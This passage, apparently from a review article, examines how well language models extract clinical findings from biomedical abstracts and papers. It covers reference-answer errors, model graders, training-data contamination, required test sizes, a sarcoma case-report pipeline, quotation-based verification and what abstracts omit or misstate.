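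The scores can't be applied directly to abstracts. The reference answers for laboratory and imaging results averaged 271 words, which is longer than some entire abstracts. Two people will rarely choose exactly the same words for an answer of that length. Shorter answers should match more often, but a paraphrase of an abstract's text would still count as a hallucination under this definition.

### Errors and real ambiguity in the reference

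*Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* (Nachbar, Yi and colleagues, 2026) compared the output of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, with a research database that hospital staff had filled in from German notes on prostate cancer patients. An expert checked the database entries for ten patients and found that about 7.5% needed correcting.

They also looked at 24 cases where the model had supplied an assessment date and the database had none. The scoring had counted all 24 as mismatches, but the notes contained a date in 23 of them, and the model had the right one in 14.

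If 7.5% of the reference answers are wrong, a system that makes no errors would score 92.5%, while a system that repeated those mistakes would score higher. Collections like BC5CDR should have fewer errors than a hospital database because two people read every abstract. But even a few errors matter when researchers compare systems that differ by one or two percentage points.

Sometimes another answer is as defensible as the one in the reference. Li and colleagues report that their annotators found it hard to decide whether to code "rosaceiform dermatitis", a rash that resembles rosacea, as rosacea or just as dermatitis. Adjudication leaves a single answer, and a system that gives the other one is marked wrong. Keeping both answers would be fairer and would show users which entries are uncertain.

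It isn't always clear whether a low score reflects ambiguous questions or a weak model. In Matheson and colleagues' test on hospital records, the models did worst on questions about timing, although two experts had agreed on about 98% of all answers. The researchers conclude that most of the hard questions had a clear answer, which people could find by comparing documents. But they acknowledge that the 98% is an average over many easy questions and that they did not record agreement for each type. The models' average scores also hid differences between questions. Accuracy was 89.6% over all answers but 84.0% when each question counted equally, and it was only 12% on one question about the reason for a hospital visit.

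Some researchers would rely less on reference answers. In AJMC's *Who Gets to Decide the Gold Standard in AI-Systematic Literature Reviews* (2026), Lizheng Shi, a professor at Tulane University, argues that a transparent, well-documented process can itself serve as the gold standard, since people already tolerate some error in fully manual reviews. Documentation helps others find mistakes, but a team can document every step of a process that misses a third of the adverse reactions, and only a comparison with correct answers would reveal how many were missed.

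### Language models as graders

Experts take a long time to grade thousands of answers, so researchers increasingly use a second language model to grade them. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that did this. In studies that compared the model's grades with experts' grades, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. Grading models may give higher scores to longer answers, fluent but weak reasoning, or output from related models. Researchers can reduce these biases by hiding which model wrote an answer, shuffling the order of the answers and repeating the grading.

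Validation figures for graders depend on which cases are included. In *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*, a study using scientific papers, the grader agreed with people on 85% of cases, with a kappa of 0.80. These figures cover only cases where the human judges had reached a consensus, so they leave out the cases most likely to confuse a grader.

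Wu and colleagues used OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, to find errors in models' reasoning about hospital records, and a clinician checked a random sample of 200. The clinician confirmed 97% of the hallucinations and 98% of the omissions that o3 had flagged. These figures measure o3's precision, but Wu and colleagues do not report its recall, so the true error rates could be well above those it measured.

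*Improving Automatic Evaluation of Large Language Models (LLMs) in Biomedical Relation Extraction* (2025) describes a check for graders that compares only totals. A grader passes if it counts the same number of extracted relations, and the same number of correct ones, as a human. It could therefore pass even if it accepted a wrong relation and rejected a right one. Validation should compare the grader's individual decisions with a human's and include answers the grader accepted, because any errors it missed will be among them.

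### Abstracts a model has already seen

NCBI Disease and BC5CDR have been public for years, so a language model's training text may include both the abstracts and the answers. A model that has memorised the answers could score well without being able to extract information accurately from new abstracts. Training on the abstracts alone is a smaller problem. Outsiders can rarely check whether either has happened because developers seldom publish their training data.

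The BC5CDR organisers guarded against a similar problem by adding 100 abstracts published in 2014 or later and keeping the answers private until the contest ended. Those answers are now public too. A new test could do the same with abstracts published after the model's training data ends. Testers could also change the facts in an old abstract, for example from "fever" to "no fever", and see whether the model's answer changes.

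A trained tagger can score higher when the test set repeats names from its training data, even if the test abstracts themselves are new. Of the 1,337 different disease names in BC5CDR's test set, 619 (46%) also occur in the abstracts provided for developing systems. Reporting scores separately for repeated and new names would show how much a tagger's accuracy depends on this overlap.

### How large a test must be

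A small test with no errors doesn't show that errors are rare. If a system makes errors at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Ruling out an error rate of 1% or more takes about 300 cases without an error, and ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single error raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out 1% would then take about 470 cases. The exact formula is better for very small tests. Even if the specialists had found no fault in any of the five Llama 3 outputs, the true share of faulty outputs could have been as high as 45%.

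Only cases where the error could occur count towards *n*. To rule out a 1% rate of reversed negations, a test needs about 300 negated findings. If one finding in 20 is negated, the test needs about 6,000 findings in total, or 300 abstracts with 20 findings each.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but findings from the same abstract are not. If a model attributes a sister's illness to the patient, it may attribute all of her symptoms to the patient too. An abstract may also repeat a term, and a model that gets it wrong once will probably do so again. Leaman and colleagues make this point about CRAFT, a collection with 99,623 annotations from only 97 full papers.

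A standard correction divides the number of findings by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of findings per abstract and ρ measures how strongly errors cluster within abstracts, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (each abstract's findings are all correct or all wrong). Suppose a test has 3,000 findings from 150 abstracts, or 20 per abstract. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 2.9 and the test is equivalent to one with about 1,030 independent findings. If there are no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is then 0.3% rather than 0.1%. If ρ is 1, the test is equivalent to one with 150 independent findings and the limit is 2%.

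When a test contains errors, researchers can allow for clustering by resampling whole abstracts, as Reichenpfader and colleagues did. They repeatedly draw a random set of abstracts from the test, with some appearing more than once, and measure how much the score varies. This doesn't work for a test without errors, because every redrawn set would also have none. The safe choice is then to treat each abstract as one case, so finding no errors in 300 abstracts shows that at most about 1% of abstracts contain one.

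## What tests on research literature have found

The sarcoma study by Reichenpfader and colleagues is probably the published test closest to everyday use. The researchers ran gpt-oss-120b on 24,588 real abstracts, each about one patient, and medical professionals checked a sample of its answers.

### Where the 53 questions came from

Most extraction projects start with questions that experts have written. In this study the model wrote them:

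1. The model read each abstract and proposed questions that the abstract answered. Each question had to call for a number, a yes or no, or one label. This produced 72,909 proposals.
2. Software merged identical questions. In two further rounds, the model merged questions that meant the same thing, which left 1,570.
3. For questions without a numerical answer, the model tidied the list of permitted labels.
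4. The researchers kept the 53 questions that came from at least 50 abstracts. Fourteen called for numbers and 39 for labels.

The cut-off of 50 was chosen to save computing time. A cut-off of ten would have kept 154 questions and nearly tripled the number of requests, from 1.3 million to 3.8 million. But the cut-off of 50 removed 97% of the questions, and in a rare cancer the unusual features may be the ones a doctor most wants to look up. Everything ran on two desktop computers, so a hospital could do the same without sending text to an outside company.

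### Accuracy by subject

Two reviewers checked the model's answers for 100 randomly chosen abstracts, and a third settled their disagreements. Each abstract had 53 questions, which made 5,300 fields in total. The comparison excluded the 4,184 fields that were blank. The model's answer exactly matched the reference in 1,059 of the remaining 1,116, or 94.9% (95% confidence interval 93.0% to 96.4%).

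Accuracy varied a lot by subject. Grouping the study's results for individual questions gives this breakdown:

| Subject | Questions | Answers compared | Wrong | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the tumour was or had spread | 9 | 196 | 31 | 84.2% |
| How long something took or lasted | 7 | 80 | 10 | 87.5% |
| Everything else | 37 | 840 | 16 | 98.1% |

The model got the biopsy diagnosis right in all 50 cases and tumour recurrence right in all 37. It was less accurate on the location of the primary lesion (27 of 39 cases, 69.2%), the location of metastases (18 of 24, 75.0%) and the time until a second tumour (7 of 10).

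Location is hard to extract because a case report often names several parts of the body. The abstract about the man with rhabdomyosarcoma mentions his chest wall, lungs, bones, lymph nodes and thyroid, but that tumour began in the chest wall. Durations can also be ambiguous, since survival can be measured from the diagnosis or from the operation. The wording of the question and its list of labels probably matter too, since answers to a very similar question, about the location of the primary tumour, scored 45 out of 47.

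The 57 disagreements were of three types:

| Type of disagreement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave an answer where the field should have been blank | 34 | 59.6% |
| The model gave a different answer from the reference | 22 | 38.6% |
| The model missed an answer | 1 | 1.8% |

Nine of the ten errors about time were wrong values. Most errors about location (24 of 31) were answers to questions that the model should have left blank, and some of the questions may have made this mistake more likely. One asked which parts of the body were affected by granulocytic sarcoma, a rare tumour made of leukaemia cells. The answer should be blank for patients with any other sarcoma. The model answered this question for 2,982 abstracts, about 12% of the collection, and 5 of the 16 answers in the checked sample should have been blank. The model may have given the site of whatever sarcoma the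 patient had.

### Why recall is unknown

The reviewers did not search the abstracts for answers the model had missed. The 94.9% is therefore almost the same as precision (1,059 of the model's 1,115 answers were right, or 95.0%), recall is unknown, and the single omission in the table doesn't mean that omissions were rare. The reviewers also saw the model's answer before judging it, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

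Even a small share of missed answers among the 4,184 blank fields would noticeably lower recall. It would be about 91% if 2% of the blanks should have had an answer, and about 82% if 5% should have.

The totals for the whole collection suggest that some questions have many omissions. According to the model's answers, surgeons removed the tumour in 13,397 cases. Surgery is a treatment, so the question about which treatments the patient received should have at least 13,397 answers too, but it has only 8,402. Unless the model was wrong about the operation, at least 4,995 abstracts have a blank where "Surgery" belongs. Failed extractions could account for some of these blanks, but there were only 6,287 failures across all 53 questions. The treatment question still has a score of 100%, because all 34 of its answers in the checked sample were correct.

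### What 94.9% means for a whole abstract

Anyone who uses a patient's whole record needs every answer in it to be right. The sample had an average of 11.16 answers per abstract. If errors are independent, the share of abstracts without an error is

0.949^11.16 ≈ 0.56, or 56%.

The number of abstracts without errors can only be estimated from the total number of errors. With 57 errors in 100 abstracts, at least 43 abstracts had none. The number would be exactly 43 if no abstract had more than one error, and 81 if every affected abstract had three.

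The true share of abstracts without an error is probably a little above 56%. The study's confidence interval, calculated by resampling whole abstracts, is about 30% wider than it would be if errors were independent, which suggests that errors cluster somewhat. These figures exclude omissions, so an abstract counted as error-free may still have missing answers.

If the sample is representative, the full collection contains about 274,000 answers, of which roughly 14,000 are wrong. These errors would hardly affect a count of men and women, since the model was right about the patient's sex in 97.4% of cases. A study of where sarcomas begin would be much less reliable if it used the model's answers about the primary lesion.

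### Fields that failed

The pipeline failed to get a valid answer to at least one question for 5,106 abstracts (20.8%), but only 0.5% of all fields failed, and at least three quarters of the affected abstracts lacked just one answer. Because each abstract had 53 questions, randomly scattered failures at a rate of 0.5% would affect about 23% of abstracts.

| Reason for failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The passage quoted as evidence was not in the abstract | 60.9% |
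| The label was not on the permitted list | 24.3% |
| The label combined several answers | 8.8% |
| The model quoted no evidence | 5.9% |

Some of the rejected answers may have been right, because a model can give the correct diagnosis but change a word in the quotation, or choose a sensible label that isn't on the list. The 57 errors in the sample are more worrying than these logged failures because all the wrong answers among them had passed the software's checks.

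### Correct answers to poor questions

The same two reviewers rated each question for clarity, relevance and correctness (whether the question and its permitted answers made medical sense). Both approved only 19 of the 53 questions on all three criteria. One approved 48 questions for correctness and the other 30, so they evidently applied different standards, but even the more lenient reviewer rejected five.

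Even correct answers are poor data if the question is badly framed. The question about the tumour's histological subtype (its finer type under the microscope) came from 4,602 abstracts, more than almost any other. After merging and tidying, it had only two permitted labels, and the model could answer it for just 308 abstracts. Both answers in the checked sample were right, so this question also scored 100%, but a researcher would learn almost nothing by using it to compare subtypes.

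All eight tumour sizes checked were correct, but the researchers could use only 1,224 of the 2,578 sizes from the whole collection in their statistics. They accepted only a single number, with or without "cm", so they would have excluded both "8 × 6 cm" and "80 mm". A separate question about tumour dimensions allowed the answer "Large".

Some questions also overlapped. Three asked for the patient's age, one of them with labels such as "40s" and "Neonate", so a single misread age could count as three errors. An expert could have found many of these faults by reading the 53 questions before the 1.3 million model requests began. Reichenpfader and colleagues recommend such a review.

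### Yes-or-no questions

Reichenpfader and colleagues also cite a 2026 pilot study by Dennstädt and colleagues, a team that overlaps with their own. In that study, gpt-oss-120b answered 23 predefined yes-or-no questions about radiotherapy case-report abstracts, with an overall F1 of 93.64%.

This is more reassuring than the 94.9% in one respect, because F1 falls when a model misses something. If the researchers calculated it over all answers together, precision and recall must both have been at least 88%. But yes-or-no questions are easier to answer than the question of where a tumour began.

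Accuracy on yes-or-no questions can be misleading when most of the correct answers are "no". A conference abstract in the European Society for Radiotherapy and Oncology's *Abstract Book PART I* (2026) describes a test of a small Qwen-based model on 94 summaries from ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. On 40 yes-or-no questions, the model's accuracy was 90.2% and its precision 86.6%, but its recall was only 61.0%. These figures imply that the correct answer was "yes" about one time in five, so a program that always answered "no" would have been right about 80% of the time.

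The same problem can arise with any schema in which most features are absent from most abstracts, although trial registrations differ from abstracts and larger models would probably miss less.

Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, asked openly available models whether each of 139 trial abstracts reported items from a standard checklist, such as how many people took part in each group. The best combination of model and prompt reached 85% accuracy. On the 99 abstracts about preventing depression, always answering "no" would have scored 70%.

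In one of their cases, the number of worked examples in the prompt changed Mixtral-8x22B's answer. An abstract described the participants as children of parents with a history of depression, and experts had judged that it reported eligibility criteria. The model answered that it did not when given one or three examples, but with five it inferred the criteria from the description and answered "yes".

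### Trial abstracts, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

*Large Language Model in Medical Information Extraction from Titles and Abstracts* (Tang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison that is now mainly of historical interest. It tested the January 2024 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the titles and abstracts of 100 papers from one medical faculty. The models had to extract the study design, sample size, data source, patients, intervention, comparison and outcomes. Each paper went through 80 runs, five for each combination of the two models and eight prompts.

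With the best prompt, GPT-4's average accuracy ranged from 0.736 to 0.978 depending on the item. The choice of model made a clear difference, but combining several prompting techniques gave no added benefit. Average sensitivity (recall) was 0.855, and specificity, the share of negatives correctly identified, was 0.735. The models were supposed to answer "NA" if an item was missing, so the lower specificity may mean that they often gave a value instead. The scores should also be treated with caution because a grader built on GPT-4 produced them.

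Models from late 2025 did well on a narrower task, identifying whether a cancer trial had met its main goal. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 on 250 trial abstracts from seven major journals. Each model was right in 96% to 97% of cases.

To check whether the models had simply remembered these public trials, Windisch and colleagues removed text and reversed the reported results:

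| What the model received | Accuracy of the three models |
|---|---|
| Title and abstract | 96–97% |
| Title only | 79–88% |
| Only the DOI, the paper's identifying code | 63–67% |
| Title and abstract with the result reversed | 96–99% |
| The reversed version with the original DOI | 95–99% |

In the last two rows, an answer counted as correct if it matched the altered text. Always answering that the trial had succeeded would have been right in 58.4% of cases, so the DOI alone helped only a little. The models nearly always followed the abstract they were given, even when it contradicted the published result. This is good evidence that memory did not produce the high scores, at least for an outcome that the abstract states plainly. But each model made only one decision per abstract, and none involved a patient's symptoms.

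A high accuracy score can also exclude abstracts that a model declined to classify. In *Show Your Work*, Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026) asked the same three models whether 200 cancer trials accepted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease or both. The models could decline if the abstract did not contain enough information. When they were not required to quote evidence, Gemini 3 Flash gave a usable answer in 98.3% of runs, Claude Opus 4.5 in 96.0% and GPT-5.2 in 86.2%. Declining is often right, but a score that covers only answered cases should be reported with the share of cases answered. When the researchers repeated each request three times, the labels rarely changed (kappas of 0.83 to 0.97).

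### Comparison with experts on full papers

*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compares four models with seven experts on a harder task. The test used 24 full papers on whether a virus related to one that causes breast tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. For each paper, the models and three of the experts filled in a long questionnaire about the evidence and its quality.

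The researchers then added each model's answers to the experts' answers and measured whether overall agreement fell. It fell with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but not with GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano. The Gemini models too often marked papers as meeting the criteria for showing that a microbe causes cancer. For example, one paper only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates, but one Gemini model marked 8 of the ten criteria as met and the other marked all ten.

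GPT-5 could match the experts in this sense and still be wrong on some answers. The experts often disagreed with each other, which makes it easier for a model to match them. With only 24 papers, the test could also have missed a modest difference between GPT-5 and the experts.

The researchers examined 75 of each model's written answers in detail. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro invented or distorted nothing, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in two answers and GPT-5 Nano in seven. By the 3/*n* rule, the true error rate could still be as high as about 4% for a model with no errors in 75 answers. Omissions were far more common. In 67 of its 75 answers, GPT-5 left out something the experts had mentioned, although most omissions were minor. In 62 answers, it added a correct detail the experts had not mentioned.

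One result suggests that models should do better on abstracts than on full papers. A human reader had found 13 contradictions in the papers. Given the full papers, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one of these, and the other two models found none. Given only the relevant sections, GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11 and GPT-5 Nano 9. The models could evidently recognise most of the contradictions but missed them in a long text. An abstract is about as short as one of these sections, so such misses should be rarer there. The other results are a poor guide to extraction from abstracts, because most of the questions required judging a paper's methods and evidence rather than recording a patient's findings.

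GPT-5 was fairly consistent. Over 30 runs on two of the papers, 92.3% of its answers to eight questions were stable.

### General models and trained taggers

Besides comparing GPT-4 with trained taggers, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, an openly available model from 2023. Hou, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*, extended their method to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The table gives the best F1 reported for each system:

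| System | Disease names (NCBI Disease) | Chemical names (BC5CDR) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA 2 13B, trained on the task | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Tagger built on PubMedBERT, trained on the task | 0.91 | 0.95 |

GPT-5 closed about a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and the trained tagger on diseases, and about a third on chemicals. Training raised scores more than using a newer model did. LLaMA 2 scored at most 0.48 on disease names when prompted, but 0.87 after training. A version already trained on millions of medical papers scored slightly lower, at 0.84, after the same training.

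GPT-5 scored an F1 of 0.69 for diseases. Hou and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to wrong boundaries, so the score doesn't mean that the model misunderstands almost a third of diseases. The sarcoma model, which only had to choose a diagnosis from a list, got all 50 biopsy diagnoses right.

The gap is smaller for some tasks. On DDI2013, a collection for testing how well systems identify drug interactions, Chen and colleagues got at most 0.33 from GPT-4, against 0.79 for a trained model. Hou and colleagues report about 0.79 for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. The large jump from GPT-4 to GPT-4o is surprising, and a difference in scoring may explain part of it.

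Hou and colleagues recommend keeping trained taggers for large-scale extraction and using GPT-5 for ambiguous cases and suspected annotation errors. That makes sense for marking every disease name in millions of abstracts, but a team with a new list of questions and no marked examples cannot train a tagger, so a general model is the practical choice.

### Which results agree

The studies agree most closely on facts that an abstract states once and plainly. Recent models get these right about 95% to 98% of the time, whether the fact is a patient's sex, a biopsy diagnosis or the main result of a trial. *CaseReportBench* reports much lower scores, partly because it compares wording strictly. Accuracy falls when a model has to choose between several places or dates in the text, as it did with timing in hospital records.

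The choice of model tends to matter more than the wording of the prompt, as Tang and colleagues found in 2024. Hou and colleagues found that adding examples to the prompt helped GPT-5 only slightly. Trained taggers still mark exact names better than language models in every comparison here, including the 2026 test on prion abstracts.

The balance between omissions and unsupported findings depends on the task. Most of the known errors in the sarcoma study were answers given where the field should have been blank, but the reviewers hadn't looked for omissions. The small model in the ESTRO test missed 39% of the "yes" answers, and GPT-5 left out many details of the virus papers without inventing any. A team can't assume its own system will make the same kind of errors as a published one.

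Most of these studies appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier. Among the 2026 models with published results, GPT-5.4 was tested on marking names in prion abstracts and GPT-5.6 Sol on matching phrases to HPO codes, but neither test required the model to extract a complete finding. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but general progress doesn't reliably predict how many fewer. For example, GPT-5 answered 95.6% of the questions correctly on MedQA, a test based on medical licensing exams, but scored only 0.69 at marking disease names.

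## Source quotations and the limits of abstracts

Many extraction systems attach a quotation to each value, so that anyone who doubts the value can find the passage behind it. A value can have a quotation and still be wrong, because three separate conditions have to hold:

- The quotation exists, meaning that its words occur in the abstract.
- The quotation supports the value, meaning that a careful reader would draw the same value from it.
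- The value is true of the patient or the study.

Suppose a system reads the invented abstract about the woman with Kikuchi disease, records that she has lupus, and quotes "Her sister has lupus." The quotation appears in the abstract but doesn't support the recorded diagnosis.

A value can also be false even when a quotation supports it. In the test by Windisch and colleagues on 200 cancer trials, seven abstracts mentioned only metastatic disease, so an annotator recorded that those trials accepted only patients whose cancer had spread. The full papers showed that the trials also accepted patients with localised disease, so the labels were wrong even though the annotator had read the abstracts correctly.

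An extraction is faithful if the abstract supports it. Comparing the two cannot show whether the extraction is also true, because that depends on the full paper and ultimately on the patients.

### How the automatic check works

The sarcoma pipeline by Reichenpfader and colleagues required the model to support every non-empty answer with a passage quoted from the abstract. Software then searched the abstract for the passage, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. If the passage wasn't there, the software returned the answer to the model with an error message. The model had up to three attempts.

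When a model retries because its quotation was not found, it can keep the wrong answer and attach a different sentence that does appear in the abstract. Storing the number of attempts with each value would therefore make sense.

These are some wrong records that a system could make from the Kikuchi abstract:

| Wrong record | Quotation | Does the check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rash: present | "She had a rash" | Yes |
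| Rash: present | "fever and swollen neck nodes" | No |
| Joint pain: present | "joint pain" | No |
| The patient's lupus: certain | "Lupus was suspected" | No |
| Antinuclear antibodies: 160 units/mL | "positive at 1:160" | No |
| Fever: HP:0001954 (recurrent fever) | "fever" | No |
| No entry for antinuclear antibodies | None | No |

The check detects only invented and altered quotations. Reichenpfader and colleagues warn that a matching passage may contain background information, describe a different tumour, or give a duration measured from the wrong starting point. In the abstract about the man with rhabdomyosarcoma, a system could quote the opening sentence as evidence that he fell ill in childhood, and the quotation would pass the check.

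Some safeguards would be easy to add. If the software required each quotation to be a whole sentence, the quotation for joint pain would include the word "no", and a reviewer would see the mistake at once. The software could also check that every number in a value occurs in its quotation, which would catch miscopied digits.

The check also rejects some good quotations. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90.1% of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals matched the source exactly. Some of the others were copied perfectly and failed only because they contained quotation marks, which the database stored with a backslash in front.

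Asking a model for a quotation can change its answer. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 78.5% of Windisch and colleagues' trials correctly without quotations and 72.5% with them, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. One possible reason for the drop is that each quotation had to be one continuous passage, and it may take two sentences to show that a trial accepted both kinds of patient.

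### From "traceable" to "safe"

Developers may be tempted to argue that their output is safe because every value is traceable. The argument needs at least four premises, and each is open to objection:

1. Every value has a quotation that exists. Software can guarantee this for the values in the record, but an omitted finding has no quotation to check.
2. If the quotation exists, it supports the value. The lupus example shows that this doesn't follow, and in tests it has often been false.
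3. If the abstract supports the value, the value is true. Abstracts leave things out, sometimes contradict their own papers, and may summarise research that a journal later retracts.
4. If every value is true, the database is accurate. One patient may appear in it twice, which distorts the totals even when both records are right.

Readers will catch what the software misses only if they read the quotations carefully. Traceability still lets them investigate an error once someone suspects it.

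### Do the quotations support the values?

When Windisch and colleagues' models gave a quotation, it nearly always existed. Three language models then judged whether each quotation supported the label, and their verdicts were much less favourable:

| Model | Quotations found in the abstract | Answers judged supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 74–79% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97% | 67–74% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 48–59% |

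The judges saw only the label and the quotation, so they may have rejected passages that made sense in context, and nobody compared their verdicts with an expert's. Gemini 3 Flash had the least support but the highest F1 on the trials it classified (0.95), so a poor quotation doesn't mean the answer is wrong. The verdicts were still useful, because keeping only the supported answers raised Claude Opus 4.5's F1 from 0.78 to between 0.86 and 0.92, though this meant discarding at least a quarter of the model's answers.

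*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap in longer answers. It tested 14 models on 222 artificial questions about four guidelines on heart disease and diabetes. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5-mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Here too, a language model judged the support, but it agreed well with two of the researchers on a sample of 70 (kappas of 0.81 and 0.86).

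Most of the unsupported details did have support in the guideline sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, but its quotations were mostly too short to show it. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant woman should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks, and its quotation covered the aspirin but not the 12 weeks. When another model searched the same sections, it found enough evidence to raise the supported share to 85.1%.

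A single database field contains less information than a sentence of advice, so its quotation should support it more often. But a quotation can still support only part of a complete finding. For example, the word "fever" supports the symptom but doesn't show who had it or when.

It is harder for a model to support its answers when it has to find its own sources. In *Nature Communications* in 2025, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues tested this with SourceCheckup, a tool that collected the web sources models cited in answers to medical questions and used a language model to judge whether they supported the answers. Half or more of the responses lacked full support, according to a summary by Zhang, Chen and colleagues. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that responses could lack full support even when their links worked and the model had retrieved documents before answering.

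That figure is for whole responses, and one unsupported statement fails the whole response. If a response makes ten statements and each has a 93% chance of being supported, the response has about a 48% chance of passing. The error rate per statement may therefore be much lower than the error rate per response. Extracting from a supplied abstract is also easier, because the model doesn't have to choose a source.

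### EviSearch: a second reading of every value

A stricter check is to have a model reread the source. *EviSearch* (Ahuja, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for full papers on prostate cancer trials. The system runs on Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, and fills in 133 columns per trial, including patient characteristics, outcomes and side effects.

1. One agent (a model with its own instructions and tools) receives the whole paper and fills in the columns. Another sees only the pages it finds by searching.
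2. A third agent extracts the values independently, then sees the other two sets of answers and chooses between them.
3. A verifier reads the cited page and writes down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed value.
4. The system sends a value to a human reviewer if the first two agents disagree or the verifier gets a different answer.

Writing an answer first is meant to stop the verifier from approving a number just because it appears on the page. Each result below is the average of two runs:

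| System | Accuracy | Values with a page and quotation | Values confirmed by a second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass by the same model | 89.0% | 0% | not done |
| Searching agent alone | 92.3% | 100% | not done |
| EviSearch | 91.7% | 100% | 98.9% |
| EviSearch after human review | 95.2% | 100% | 98.9% |

The 100% is guaranteed by design, since EviSearch admits no value without a source, so it is less informative than the gap between the other two figures. A second reading confirmed 98.9% of the values, yet the table was only 91.7% accurate. One likely reason is that the same model did both readings and could misunderstand a column the same way twice.

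Blank cells are another reason, because they have no quotation to verify. The last row of the table is based on a reviewer correcting every error in the 15.6% of cells that EviSearch flagged. If the reviewer also corrected every cell that the first two agents both left empty, accuracy would rise to 98.0%, so more than half of the remaining loss in accuracy came from blank cells.

About 27% of the flagged cells were wrong, and they accounted for 40% of all errors. By these figures, roughly 7% of the unflagged cells were also wrong. Flagging is a good way to decide what to review first, but it doesn't rule out errors in the remaining cells.

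Ahuja and colleagues also tried a version that kept a value only if the verifier reproduced it. Of the values this rule removed, 53% were correct. Claude Opus 5 scored all these results against clinicians' answers. Abstracts are much shorter than papers, so a second reading should miss less, but the problem with blank fields would remain.

### What abstracts leave out

Even a perfect extraction system can only record what the abstract contains. Most measurements of what abstracts omit come from studies that compare trial abstracts with CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* examined 400 abstracts published from 2015 to 2023 and found that the median abstract met 43.3% of the checklist. Laï-king and Paroubek used two collections, in which abstracts of trials on preventing depression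 reported 30% of the items and abstracts of COVID-19 trials reported 48%.

Lack of space only partly explains why abstracts are incomplete. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, the abstracts of 651 surgical trials scored an average of 9.1 out of 25 for completeness. A language model rewrote them from the full papers in 250 words, and the average rose to 16.5. Allowing 300 words added less than one point.

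The sarcoma records suggest similar gaps in case reports. The model recorded radiotherapy as a treatment in 1,663 abstracts but a total radiation dose in only 448. It may have missed some doses, but authors probably left out many more. A researcher could use these records to find patients who had radiotherapy, but not to work out what dose patients usually receive.

Leaving harms out of abstracts matters most for drug safety. *Spin on adverse effects in abstracts of systematic reviews of orthodontic interventions* cites an overview in which 47% of trial abstracts reported harms before a 2004 standard recommended reporting them, and 54% did afterwards. If an abstract doesn't mention liver damage, that is very weak evidence that none occurred.

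Information missing from an abstract is sometimes missing from the full paper too. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* cites a review of 133 trial reports from 2006 and 2007. Of these reports, 27% gave no information on severe adverse events, and 48% gave none on patients who withdrew because of an adverse event.

### When the abstract and the paper disagree

Omissions seem to be far more common than contradictions. *The assessment of language restrictions in abstracts of systematic reviews in dentistry* compared 319 abstracts with their full papers on whether the reviewers had excluded studies in some languages. The abstract did not report this in 250 cases, though the full paper did in 227 of them. Of the 69 abstracts that did report it, 63 matched the paper, four contradicted it, and for two the paper gave no information. Language restrictions are a minor detail of method, and the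 pattern may differ for results, which authors have more reason to present favourably.

Some evidence suggests that abstracts can misrepresent the papers they summarize. *Analysis of P Values in the Abstract Compared With the Main Text* looked at trials of a cell therapy for knee arthritis. Abstracts were more than three times as likely as main texts to report statistically significant results, and 9.8% of abstracts left out the trial's main outcome. The same article cites older work that found inconsistencies between abstract and paper in 75% of studies on lower-spine surgery.

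An abstract can also mislead even when its numbers are correct. Researchers call wording "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Spin in the Titles and Abstracts* examined 66 allergy and immunology trials whose outcomes were not statistically significant, and 35 of them (53%) had spin in the title or abstract. A system that records "treatment effective: yes" from such an abstract may reflect its wording accurately but misreport the trial's result. When the abstract gives numbers for the main outcome, extracting them is safer than extracting the stated conclusion.

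There is less evidence on reports about individual patients. *Stepwise surgical management of rectal foreign bodies*, a review that includes published case series, identifies three reports whose abstracts differed from their results. The reviewers note that such discrepancies are visible only in the full text, not in a summary table.

### Duplicate and retracted reports

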